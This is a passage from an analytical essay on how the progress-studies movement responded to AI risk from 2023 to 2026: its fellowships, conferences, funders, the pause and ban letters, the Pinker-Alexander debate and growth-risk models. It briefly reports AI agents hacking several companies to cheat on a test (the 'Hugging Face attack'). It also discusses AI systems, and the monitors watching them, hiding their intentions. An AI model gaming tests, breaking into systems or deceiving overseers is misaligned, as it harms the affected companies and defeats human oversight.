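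All three articles are mainly about how AI will fit into existing institutions. Three articles are too few to represent the movement's writing, and Crawford has published several essays on AI safety. The newsletter of his Roots of Progress Institute is a slightly broader sample, with 12 posts between 20 April and 3 September 2026. Judging by their titles and subtitles, eight were announcements, job advertisements or news of the institute's programmes. Of the four essays, two were about the founding of the United States, one was about how Crawford uses AI when he writes, and one covered AI along with stagnation, populism and "wokeism". None was mainly about the danger from AI. The period is short and ends just before the alarm of September, so it shows only that the newsletter didn't regularly cover the subject that summer.

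### The writing fellowship

The Roots of Progress Institute's largest investment in new writers is its Blog-Building Intensive, which began in 2023. According to the institute's *Announcing the 2026 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* (2026), fellows take a ten-week course and publish four essays, one every other week. A professional editor, the institute's staff and the other fellows comment on their work.

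The programme has grown quickly. The Roots of Progress Institute (2025) planned to take 25 people for its third cohort but chose 31 from over 400 applicants. The institute's *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026) lists 41 people, although the institute has also given the total as 42 and 43.

AI is one of the main interests of the 2026 cohort. Eleven of the 41 fellows mention working on or writing about AI, either in that announcement or in the longer biographies in the Roots of Progress Institute's *The Roots of Progress Fellowship* (2026). Counted the same way, about half a dozen work on education. Eleven is a generous count because it includes an engineer who writes about the chip industry and an investor in African companies for whom AI is one topic among many.

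Four of the eleven deal with the dangers of AI:

- Abi Olvera, a former diplomat, researches AI risk but writes mostly about the politics of abundance.
- Sophie Kim studies the conditions under which the United States and China might cooperate on AI, and writes about AI and biosecurity.
- An anonymous author called Inferential Gap, who has spent most of a career in China's AI industry, explains Chinese AI safety and governance to Western readers.
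- Morgan Livingston has worked on AI policy in the Senate and the White House, and asks how governments can keep up if AI speeds up research.

Two of the four are interested in cooperation between the United States and China, which Cowen assumes is unattainable when he argues for going ahead. The other seven cover subjects such as AI in law, neuroscience, recruitment and global health.

Earlier cohorts included several people who had already made AI safety their career. Steven Adler, a 2025 fellow, spent four years at OpenAI, where he led the team that tested models for dangerous capabilities. He now writes about how to avoid an AI catastrophe and reach a very good future. Rosie Campbell, a 2024 fellow, left research engineering in 2017 to work on steering AI because she thought it could lead to either abundance or disaster. Robert Long, also a 2024 fellow, co-founded an organisation that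 evaluates whether AI systems might be conscious. Fin Moorhouse, from the first cohort, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Their presence shows that the institute welcomes people who are worried about AI, but not that the fellowship made them worried, since they had formed their views before they arrived. A better test of the institute's priorities is whether it seeks out such writers or simply accepts good ones who apply. Its description of the fellowship emphasises clear, persuasive writing on technical and policy topics, which suggests that it mostly chooses writers and lets them choose their subjects.

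### Three conferences

The movement holds its annual conference in Berkeley, California. About 200 people came in 2024 and over 350 in 2025, and the institute planned for about 400 in October 2026.

Alexander's report that most people he met in 2024 supported AI despite their worries is still the best evidence of what ordinary attendees think, though he warned that he might have talked to an unrepresentative group. He joked that these supporters expected AI to threaten humanity within ten years and hoped that, if everyone fought really hard, they could shorten that to five. He added that he had a little of this impulse himself and would always be slightly suspicious of anyone who didn't. The institute reprinted the passage on the web page for its 2026 conference.

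The 2025 and 2026 programmes are easier to compare. This table uses the speaker lists in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025* and *Progress Conference 2026*. The 2026 list is an initial one from several months before the event.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main track on AI | "AI Protopia", about how AI can improve the world | "AI & Robotics", about AI in the physical world |
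| Place of AI safety | Not in the track's description | A topic in the "Security & Resilience" track |
| Speakers listed | 62 | 27 |
| Speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 |
| Speakers from Andreessen Horowitz | 2 | 0 |

Speakers from the three leading AI companies made up only about 5 percent of the 2025 list, but one of them, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had the most prominent slot. One reader had responded to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2025* (2025) with "Altman? Seriously??" On stage, Altman and Cowen discussed when GPT-6 would come out, whether AI was a bubble, and how AI might affect profit margins in food, health care and housing.

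The institute later shared seven recordings from the AI track. Besides Altman's conversation, they covered AI in science and government, free speech, X's Community Notes, and how to start an AI company. Emmett Shear, who runs the start-up Softmax, argued that modern institutions have become too complex because they pursue their targets too rigidly. An AI system can also pursue a target too rigidly, so his argument could bear on alignment, but his description of the talk was about society. The institute did not advertise any of the seven as a talk about catastrophic risk.

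Conversations between talks were less restricted. Arun Rao spoke with more than 80 attendees and reported in *Inside the Minds Building the Future* that almost everyone in the field now expected AI to match the best human experts at work done on a computer within two to ten years. People disagreed more about superintelligence. A few discussed how to align it, and one asked what prompt you would type into it before letting it act on its own. Another question was who should be liable if an AI agent hired computing power from a rogue state.

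Rao works on alignment, so he may have had more of these conversations than most people. The chemist Corin Wagen, who spoke at the same conference, was instead surprised by how optimistic the typical attendee was about AI for science. Both accounts could be accurate, because someone who expects AI to transform research within a few years has reason to be excited about the cures it might produce and also nervous about AI itself.

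In 2026 the organisers made safety an official subject with a Security & Resilience track, which covered AI safety along with pandemics, cryptography, supply chains and manufacturing. The track's description resembles Crawford's essay about how cities stopped burning in that it attributes safety to people deliberately making and combining many small improvements. The initial speakers included Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who has warned about engineered pandemics, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has written AI safety bills.

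This was a real change from the previous year, but AI safety was still only one topic in one of three tracks. Grouping it with supply chains also makes it easier to treat as an ordinary engineering problem. Crawford would approve of that approach, but it gives little weight to the possibility that a superintelligence could defeat every protection at once.

When it sought sponsors, the Roots of Progress Institute said in *Announcing Progress Conference 2026* (2026) that people can fight technological change, let it happen or channel it towards human flourishing. It presented the third as the movement's way, and the same appeal in its sponsorship brochure compared technological change to a flood. The comparison fits the movement's middle position, but it also implies that nobody can stop technological change. Many people who want a pause in AI development would dispute that, because a company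 can decide not to train a model.

The mood was much darker at The Curve, an annual AI conference, in Berkeley in October 2026. Steve Newman, another 2024 fellow, runs the institute that holds it. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, found it warm and chatty on the surface, with fear "bordering on panic" underneath. The guests were AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, politicians and journalists, so their mood can't be taken as the progress movement's. But Newman's role shows that some people the movement had trained were now working on AI risk and hearing a great deal of alarm.

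### Where the money comes from

The conference depends on sponsors because, by the institute's account, ticket revenue covers only part of the cost. Regular tickets for 2026 cost $700, so 400 people paying full price would bring in $280,000. Sponsorships ranged from $5,000 to $150,000, and one at the top level would equal about 214 regular tickets.

No leading AI company was among the early sponsors of the Progress Conference in 2025 or 2026, though AI companies may have joined later. The 2025 conference had ten sponsors at first, and the Roots of Progress Institute's *More great speakers join Progress Conference 2025* (2025) added seven. The announcement for 2026 named 14. The sponsors were mostly foundations, think tanks and other non-profits, along with a few firms such as the trading company Jane Street.

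Some of the early funding came from organisations that take AI risk very seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, sponsored the 2025 conference. Open Philanthropy also sponsored it, and did so again in 2026 under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving has several other ties to the movement. Alexander Berger, who made the case for its American policy grants, spoke at the 2025 conference. Mousa, who wrote the article about radiologists, leads its grantmaking where AI, global health and economic growth overlap, and joined the 2026 fellowship. Another 2026 fellow, the economist Michael Wiebe, is reviewing housing research for Coefficient Giving. But its support for the movement doesn't necessarily pay for work on AI safety.

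The fellowship has two sponsors of its own, the Cosmos Institute and Alpha. The Cosmos Institute wants philosophers to help shape AI so that it serves human flourishing, and its founder, Brendan McCord, was on the 2026 list of speakers. Alpha runs schools where pupils spend two hours a day learning core subjects with personalised technology and the rest of the day on projects and life skills. Both sponsors have reasons to hope that AI goes well, but don't need it to develop as fast as possible.

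Cowen's Emergent Ventures supports alignment research and many unrelated projects. Alex Araki, a 2026 fellow who has received one of its grants, spent ten years developing drugs for diseases of ageing and now works on classifying chronic pain.

Collison has put most of his effort into science and public policy. In April 2020 he and Cowen launched Fast Grants to fund Covid research. The next year he co-founded the Arc Institute, a non-profit biomedical research laboratory. In 2026 he started the Rhine Group, a policy forum and think tank, with Mario Draghi, the former prime minister of Italy. None of these is an AI safety organisation.

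The Arc Institute's work shows how closely the benefits and dangers of AI are connected. In 2026 it published the first viral genome designed by AI. Scientists could use this ability to develop new treatments, but it is also a reason to want companies that make DNA to check what their customers order, which IFP supports. A funder who wants biology to advance for decades, and not just quickly, should want these checks, because one disaster could lead governments to shut down the whole field.

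These projects are small compared with what the movement's richest supporters can afford. In 2018 Stripe gave $1 million to California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. By November 2026, Collison had given $33 million, 220 times the conference's top sponsorship, to the campaign against a proposed one-off tax on California's billionaires. So although the movement's conferences and fellowships are a good guide to what its members discuss, its wealthiest backers could do much more about AI if they made it a priority.

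### Ties to AI companies

Several people who shape the movement would gain if AI companies did well. Stripe processes payments for AI companies, including OpenAI, so it earns more when they sell more. In April 2025, Collison joined the board of Meta, which develops its own AI models. Stripe's magazine sponsored the reception for speakers and supporters before the 2026 conference, which the institute planned to hold at Stripe's offices.

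Some speakers also have a stake in AI companies, as investors or employees. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave the 2025 talk on starting an AI company, had invested in several of the companies he drew lessons from. Santi Ruiz, who writes the policy newsletter Statecraft, appeared as a speaker from the Institute for Progress in 2025 and from Anthropic in 2026. When people move from the movement's think tanks to AI companies, those who remain may hesitate to criticise their friends or a possible future employer.

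None of this proves that money changed anyone's mind about AI. Cowen published his book on the moral case for growth in 2018, years before ChatGPT, and his enthusiasm for AI follows from views he already held. The movement's writing also doesn't always suit the companies. A firm that sells software to hospitals wouldn't welcome an article explaining that AI hasn't replaced radiologists, though a company that wanted to calm fears about job losses might.

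Sponsors' influence would be harder to detect if it worked by keeping some subjects off the programme. The 2025 AI recordings are consistent with this, since they include a conversation between Altman and Cowen but no talk devoted to catastrophic risk. But the Future of Life Institute was also a sponsor that year, and its sponsorship didn't lead to a talk about pausing AI. The simplest explanation is that the organisers invited people who shared their hopes for the technology. They gave safety more room in 2026, with no obvious commercial reason to do so.

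The ties still matter for judging what members of the movement say. A reader can check Mousa's claims about radiologists against hospital data, and Collison's place on Meta's board doesn't affect the result. Someone's private estimate that a superintelligence will probably be safe is much harder to check. People more easily believe what suits them when there is little evidence, so a director, investor or employee of an AI company should disclose that interest whenever they argue that AI development should go ahead. Safety researchers and the groups that pay them should do the same, because their funding also depends on how dangerous people think AI is.

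## Responses to calls to pause or stop AI, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners published several appeals about AI and invited well-known people to sign them. Signing one is a clearer commitment than speaking at a conference, and a refusal is informative when the person explains it. Silence is harder to interpret, because many people never sign open letters. The appeals asked for very different things, so someone could consistently sign one and refuse another.

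### The two appeals of 2023

The first appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on all important developers, and wanted governments to impose it if companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that everybody followed them.

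In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers had to clarify that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling their existing systems.

The letter also called for permanent changes, including new AI regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm AI causes. Crawford opposes new AI agencies, so these changes conflict with his views more than a temporary pause does. Cowen had rejected waiting altogether in his essay that month, mainly because he expected China to keep developing AI. A pause that covered every important developer would meet that objection, but Cowen didn't believe anyone could negotiate one.

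The letter's precedents are human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and experiments that make germs more dangerous. These show that societies can hold back a technology, but hardly any company was making money from them. By 2023 AI companies had paying customers and expected many more, so a pause would have cost them far more than the ban on cloning cost anyone.

The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but very few heads of AI companies. The laboratories kept training their models. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the argument had made the public more uneasy about AI.

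The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came in May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed, which they could do because the statement didn't specify how to reduce the risk.

So did several people with connections to the progress movement:

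- Vitalik Buterin signed six months before he published his first essay on d/acc, so he was already worried about extinction when he proposed building defences.
- Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist, later joined the speakers for the movement's 2026 conference.
- Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company, has also written about metascience.
- Josh Wolfe co-founded Lux Capital, the investment firm that later interviewed Crawford about his book.
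- Holden Karnofsky signed as well, as did Dustin Moskovitz, who largely paid for Open Philanthropy. Both come from effective altruism.

Most of these people are allied with progress studies or close to it. Cowen, Collison and Crawford are not among the first 200 names on the list, which include the company heads and most of the other famous signatories. Crawford's absence is weak evidence about his views, since he wrote in 2023 that technologists should take AI risk seriously. Cowen's absence fits his published view. He calls extinction a "distant possibility", so he would be unlikely to rank it with nuclear war.

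The statement was so short that it was easy to sign but hard to act on. Someone who wanted to stop AI could agree with it, and so could a chief executive who thought his company should build superintelligence first because it would be the most careful.

### The call for a ban in 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand than in its pause letter. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. By late 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

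The three appeals drew different signatories. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, no leader of an AI company had signed the 2025 statement as of that October. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton had signed it, along with public figures from across politics and religion. The company heads were willing to say publicly that AI might cause extinction, but not to support a ban on the technology they were trying to build.

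A ban on superintelligence would be narrower than the pause proposed in 2023 in that it would leave ordinary AI products alone, but it would be much harder to apply. The 2023 letter set its threshold at GPT-4, which already existed, so a company could tell roughly when a new model would cross it. Nobody can measure in advance whether the next model will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. To stop companies before that point, a government would have to limit something it can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run. Crawford and Verdon both oppose licences based on such limits.

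The Future of Life Institute sponsored that year's Progress Conference, which suggests that the movement saw the campaigners as people to argue with rather than enemies.

### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 affected the public more than any of the letters. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His post accusing the two companies of recklessness drew about 170 million views. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with him about the danger but thought the company was doing its best.

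Smith, an economics blogger who is more an ally of the progress movement than a member, couldn't see why this resignation had become so famous. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, including Hinton in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024. Smith also names Steven Adler, who later became a Roots of Progress Institute writing fellow. Surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers thought extinction was possible. In one Smith cites, the average estimate of the risk was 15 to 20 percent, well above the median because some researchers gave very high figures.

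Smith suggests that events had made people readier to listen. AI had just solved a famous problem in mathematics. A swarm of AI agents had also tried to cheat on a test by hacking several companies, in what became known as the Hugging Face attack, after one of the victims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown because of that attack and because AI might soon be able to improve itself without human help. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed.

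Among politicians, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who worked on it. Donald Trump resisted calls for a slowdown.

Smith thought that sceptics and China still had to become properly scared, as he put it in his subtitle. His point about China answers Cowen's main objection to slowing down. Cowen treats China's determination to race as a fact that Americans must accept, while Smith thinks it could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that the technology might kill them as well. Neither view is certain, but it is worth trying to persuade those leaders before giving up on an agreement.

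Others close to the movement responded without calling for a halt. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up Cowen's challenge to make predictions that investors could use. In October, the Institute for Progress was still arguing for a larger American lead over China, so the alarm had not led it to support a general pause.

Sceptics outside the movement also responded. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, replied to Coxon's television appearance within days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false stories about his career and valued his account of what people inside the companies believed. But Marcus thought some of Coxon's claims were speculative and told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Coxon's experience makes him a good witness to his colleagues' fears, but not an authority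 on whether those fears will come true.

Others suspected that the companies were exaggerating the danger to impress investors, distract from present harms or persuade governments to exclude smaller rivals. Alexander answered in October that most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no tie to an AI company, and 72 percent of respondents wanted safety research to get higher priority. The company leaders had also given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. That is good evidence that they are sincere, though some of them could still benefit from rules that kept competitors out.

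### Stopping now, later or never

Some campaigners wanted the careful AI companies to stop immediately, even if others didn't, and their employees to resign. Scott Alexander, though one of the best-known writers worried about AI, argued against this strategy. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who doesn't speak for the progress movement, sided with Alexander in November and went further in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent of the company.

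Decker says that for at least three years, AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone. An AI could not survive without people to run power stations and make chips, since nobody has enough robots to replace them. He also doubts that a system could become far more capable within hours by improving itself, because each new generation of models has needed far more computing power than the last.

The point about robots applies only to an AI that cares about its own survival. Decker himself names two other dangers that don't require robots, though he considers both unlikely: hackers tricking the great powers into a war, and people using AI to make biological weapons.

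His main reason for waiting is that a lead is useful only once. If the careful companies are *L* months ahead and stop for *p* months while their rivals continue, then

remaining lead = *L* − *p*

The Institute for Progress estimates that America leads China in AI by eight months. By that estimate, a six-month American pause would cut the lead to two months, and a year-long pause would put China four months ahead, assuming that Chinese companies kept up their pace without American models to copy. Decker would rather keep the lead until models are truly dangerous, and then use it for monitoring and delays.

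This objection applies to a pause by one country or a few companies, but the signatories of 2023 had asked every important developer to stop together, which would leave the lead unchanged. Saving the lead for later also requires recognising when to use it. If AI begins to automate its own development, that moment could pass quickly, and a company that had planned to pause later might wait too long.

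Decker's final argument is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has succeeded, because an AI system could always be hiding its intentions, and so could the AI systems that monitor it. He concludes that a pause until alignment is solved would be permanent. But he also compares alignment to language. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, a visitor who hears an islander say "gavagai" on seeing a rabbit can't prove that the word means "rabbit". People manage to communicate anyway, and Decker is content with communication that is "solved enough". The same standard could end a pause. The 2025 statement asks for broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe, which is demanding but doesn't require proof.

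### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The clearest argument about the danger itself was between Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker isn't part of progress studies, but his books have made him probably the best-known defender of the idea that life has been getting better. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, tired of Pinker's remarks about AI on social media, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs more than truth. He called most stories of AI doom preposterous but offered to exchange arguments in writing.

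Pinker's first argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to AI and ends in omniscience. He adds that an intelligent system can't learn about the world by thought alone and has to observe and experiment, as people do.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. He points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He adds that the generations of AI models that translate best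 also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

Alexander also used Pinker's record against him. They had disagreed about the same question by email in 2022. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, but Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the time of the 2026 exchange, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

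The record clearly favours Alexander on whether AI would keep getting smarter. It is weaker evidence against Pinker's point about experiments, because a mathematician can prove a theorem without a laboratory. If a new drug takes one year of thinking and four years of waiting to see what happens to patients, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people would cut the total only from five years to about four. The need for experiments could slow many of the benefits of AI, and some of the dangers. It offers much less protection against an AI that attacks computers, since a program can test thousands of attacks in an afternoon.

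The commentator Richard Hanania had found Pinker's side more persuasive in an earlier correspondence about whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania credits Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, another critic of AI doom arguments, with changing his views considerably. Diminishing returns would make a superintelligence less overwhelming, but it could still be dangerous if a small advantage were enough to win.

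The second argument, which Pinker made in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that being smart is different from wanting something. In his view, people crave dominance because of how they evolved, and engineers have no reason to build that craving into a machine. He was still making this argument in November 2026. The first question listed for the podcast episode described in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) is whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

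Alexander answers that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, and that it could then seek power without craving dominance, because power is useful for so many other goals. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both Pinker and Alexander. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which fits Pinker's view that machines don't naturally want to rule anyone. But they did so by breaking into other companies' computers, which their developers hadn't wanted. Pinker's argument removes one reason to expect a hostile AI, but not the more common one, which is that developers still can't reliably choose what a system will do to reach its goal.

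In November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, a superintelligence makes people rich and healthy, then kills almost all of them with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that 2027 was then only six weeks away. But that forecast was for the arrival of very advanced AI, and the most likely single year can come well before the date by which the forecasters thought it had an even chance of arriving. Errors in the scenario's details would count more against the forecasters than against the general worry.

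Pinker also attacked Alexander's estimates of the odds of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody that judges the exchange in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's phrase for such figures, "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that these odds are guesses, but the difference between one in five and one in three hardly matters for policy, because a government that believed the odds were even one in twenty would treat AI as an emergency.

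Robbins observes that the two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban. They could still disagree strongly about which regulations are worth having, because someone who expects hacking and fraud will want different rules from someone who thinks everyone might die.

### Who changed their minds

Pinker and Alexander ended their exchange with about the same views they had started with, and Cowen still did not support a slowdown. The largest public changes of position were among people who run AI companies. Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023 but not the pause letter, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Amodei said he had come to think over the previous few months that investing in safety wasn't enough without slower progress. He changed his mind because of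 an actual attack by AI agents and the prospect of AI that improves itself. Musk's position changed less, since he had already asked for a pause in 2023. But agreeing that the industry should slow down is much easier than slowing down first, and Amodei's proposal depended on the companies coordinating.

By 2025, critics had persuaded Buterin, who is closer to the progress movement, that building defences might take too long unless limits on computing power were available as a fallback. Crawford used coding agents in 2026 and was impressed but not alarmed.

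The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, another ally of the movement, shortened his forecast for superintelligence during 2026. Early that year he would have put it most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he wrote that he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof. There is no comparable test for whether a superintelligence is safe, and if Patel is right about the timing, people have until about 2030 to find one.

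## Does faster growth raise or lower the chance of catastrophe?

Cowen thinks that wealth and safety usually go together, while Ord worries that faster progress could bring the end of humanity closer. Economists and philosophers have built formal models to find out when each of them would be right. Most of these models use a hazard rate, which is the probability per year that a given disaster happens if it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rates of all future years gives a total hazard *H*, and

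chance that humanity survives = e^(−*H*)

A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds up to 10 percent over a century, so the chance of surviving the century is about 90 percent. If the rate stays at 0.1 percent forever, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Humanity can have a long future only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep the total finite.

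### Less time in danger

While at Columbia University, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an early version of the model that people in the progress movement have welcomed most warmly. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, which introduces his essay for Works in Progress, he concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) called the essay very useful. The economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and spelled out what it requires.

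State risk is the danger that comes from having a technology, as opposed to inventing it. If the annual chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress lowers the total risk because society spends less time at the dangerous levels. For example, if a dangerous stretch lasts 100 years at 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. At double the speed, it lasts 50 years and the chance is about 10 percent.

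Stopping growth is the worst choice in this setting, because today's hazard rate would then last forever. Going back to a safer time wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Each year might be less dangerous at first, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs again.

This argument assumes that technology eventually makes the world safe. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. It also assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample where that fails. Safety measures improve with the calendar, however fast technology moves, so that

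hazard rate in year *t* = technology level ÷ (1 + *t*)²

If technology grows in line with (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows in line with (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total hazard has no limit and the chance of survival is zero. AI could easily resemble this example, because alignment experiments and legislation take time and don't necessarily speed up when companies train better models.

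### How wealth could buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let society respond to the danger. *A* is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and *x* is the share that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by doing without profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is

constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. When *A* doubles and people consume all of it, the hazard rate doubles. If people keep their old level of consumption instead, *x* halves and so does the hazard rate. If they consume 41 percent more than before, the hazard rate stays the same.

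Their choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, rich people gain so little from consuming more that they would rather protect their lives. The hazard rate therefore rises while people are poor and accept new dangers, and falls once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop. If γ is 1 or below, the hazard rate never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain even under the best policy.

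The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses a γ of 1.5 and a hazard rate that is about 0.1 percent today and peaks around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65 percent in the simulation. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises this chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger.

That is a small benefit for a decade of progress. Making the hazard rate 2.6 percent lower in every future year, for example 0.097 percent instead of 0.100 percent, would do about as much good. So even in a model where growth makes people safer, a modest improvement in safety policy can do as much good as a large acceleration.

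The model's main weakness is that it assumes a single planner who always chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also cite research finding that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal.

In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft gave a reason to expect such failures. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting rich doesn't remove that fear. The United States is much richer than it was in 1949 and still has nuclear weapons.

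According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version treated consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that technology raises the hazard rate directly, and they think it now withstands his objection.

People buy more safety as they get richer, but only while people control the money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers an economy run by AI. If developers fixed the AI's values before anyone realised that growth was adding to the danger, the AI might underestimate the danger and never pay for protection.

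### Danger from inventing

Some dangers come from the moment of invention. An experiment might release a new germ, or a company might switch on an AI system that it can't control. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If society doesn't respond, the yearly hazard at a given level of technology is proportional to

(speed of invention)^ζ

Suppose scientists will run ten dangerous experiments, one a year, each adding 1 percent to the total hazard. If they run two a year and ζ (zeta) is 1, the yearly hazard doubles but the experiments take half as long, so the chance of catastrophe doesn't change. Any catastrophe would come sooner, though, which is Ord's worry. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples, and the chance of catastrophe rises from about 10 percent to 18 percent. That could happen if hurried researchers skip checks or have no time to learn from one experiment before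 starting the next.

Once a society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, and keeps choosing the best policy, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit is 5, so even a ζ of 2 would be within it. But this result depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new germs protects people however many laboratories are at work, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates this advantage, and they don't claim to have settled how growth affects transition risk.

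In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may well be high. In a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that faster growth gets people out of dangerous states sooner, but raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of experiments.

A simple case shows what the safest speed depends on. If ζ is 2 and policy doesn't respond, then

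safest speed ÷ current speed = √(yearly state risk ÷ yearly transition risk at the current speed)

If existing technology such as nuclear weapons adds 0.4 percent a year to the chance of catastrophe and new inventions add 0.1 percent, society should go twice as fast. If the figures are reversed, it should go half as fast. People who think a misaligned superintelligence is the greatest danger are mostly worried about transition risk, the risk from new inventions, so they can accept this framework and still want AI to slow down.

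In Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, Pethokoukis used the 2024 paper to argue that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all", though he acknowledged that another economist had reached a more cautious result. The paper doesn't support his conclusion, because its clearest results are about speeding up all technology together, not AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that if Andreessen is read as opposing heavy regulation of AI on principle, their paper doesn't support that view.

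### How much risk AI is worth

The more cautious economist was Charles Jones of Stanford, who also co-wrote the study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. If AI carries a one-time risk *d* of killing everyone, using it is worthwhile when

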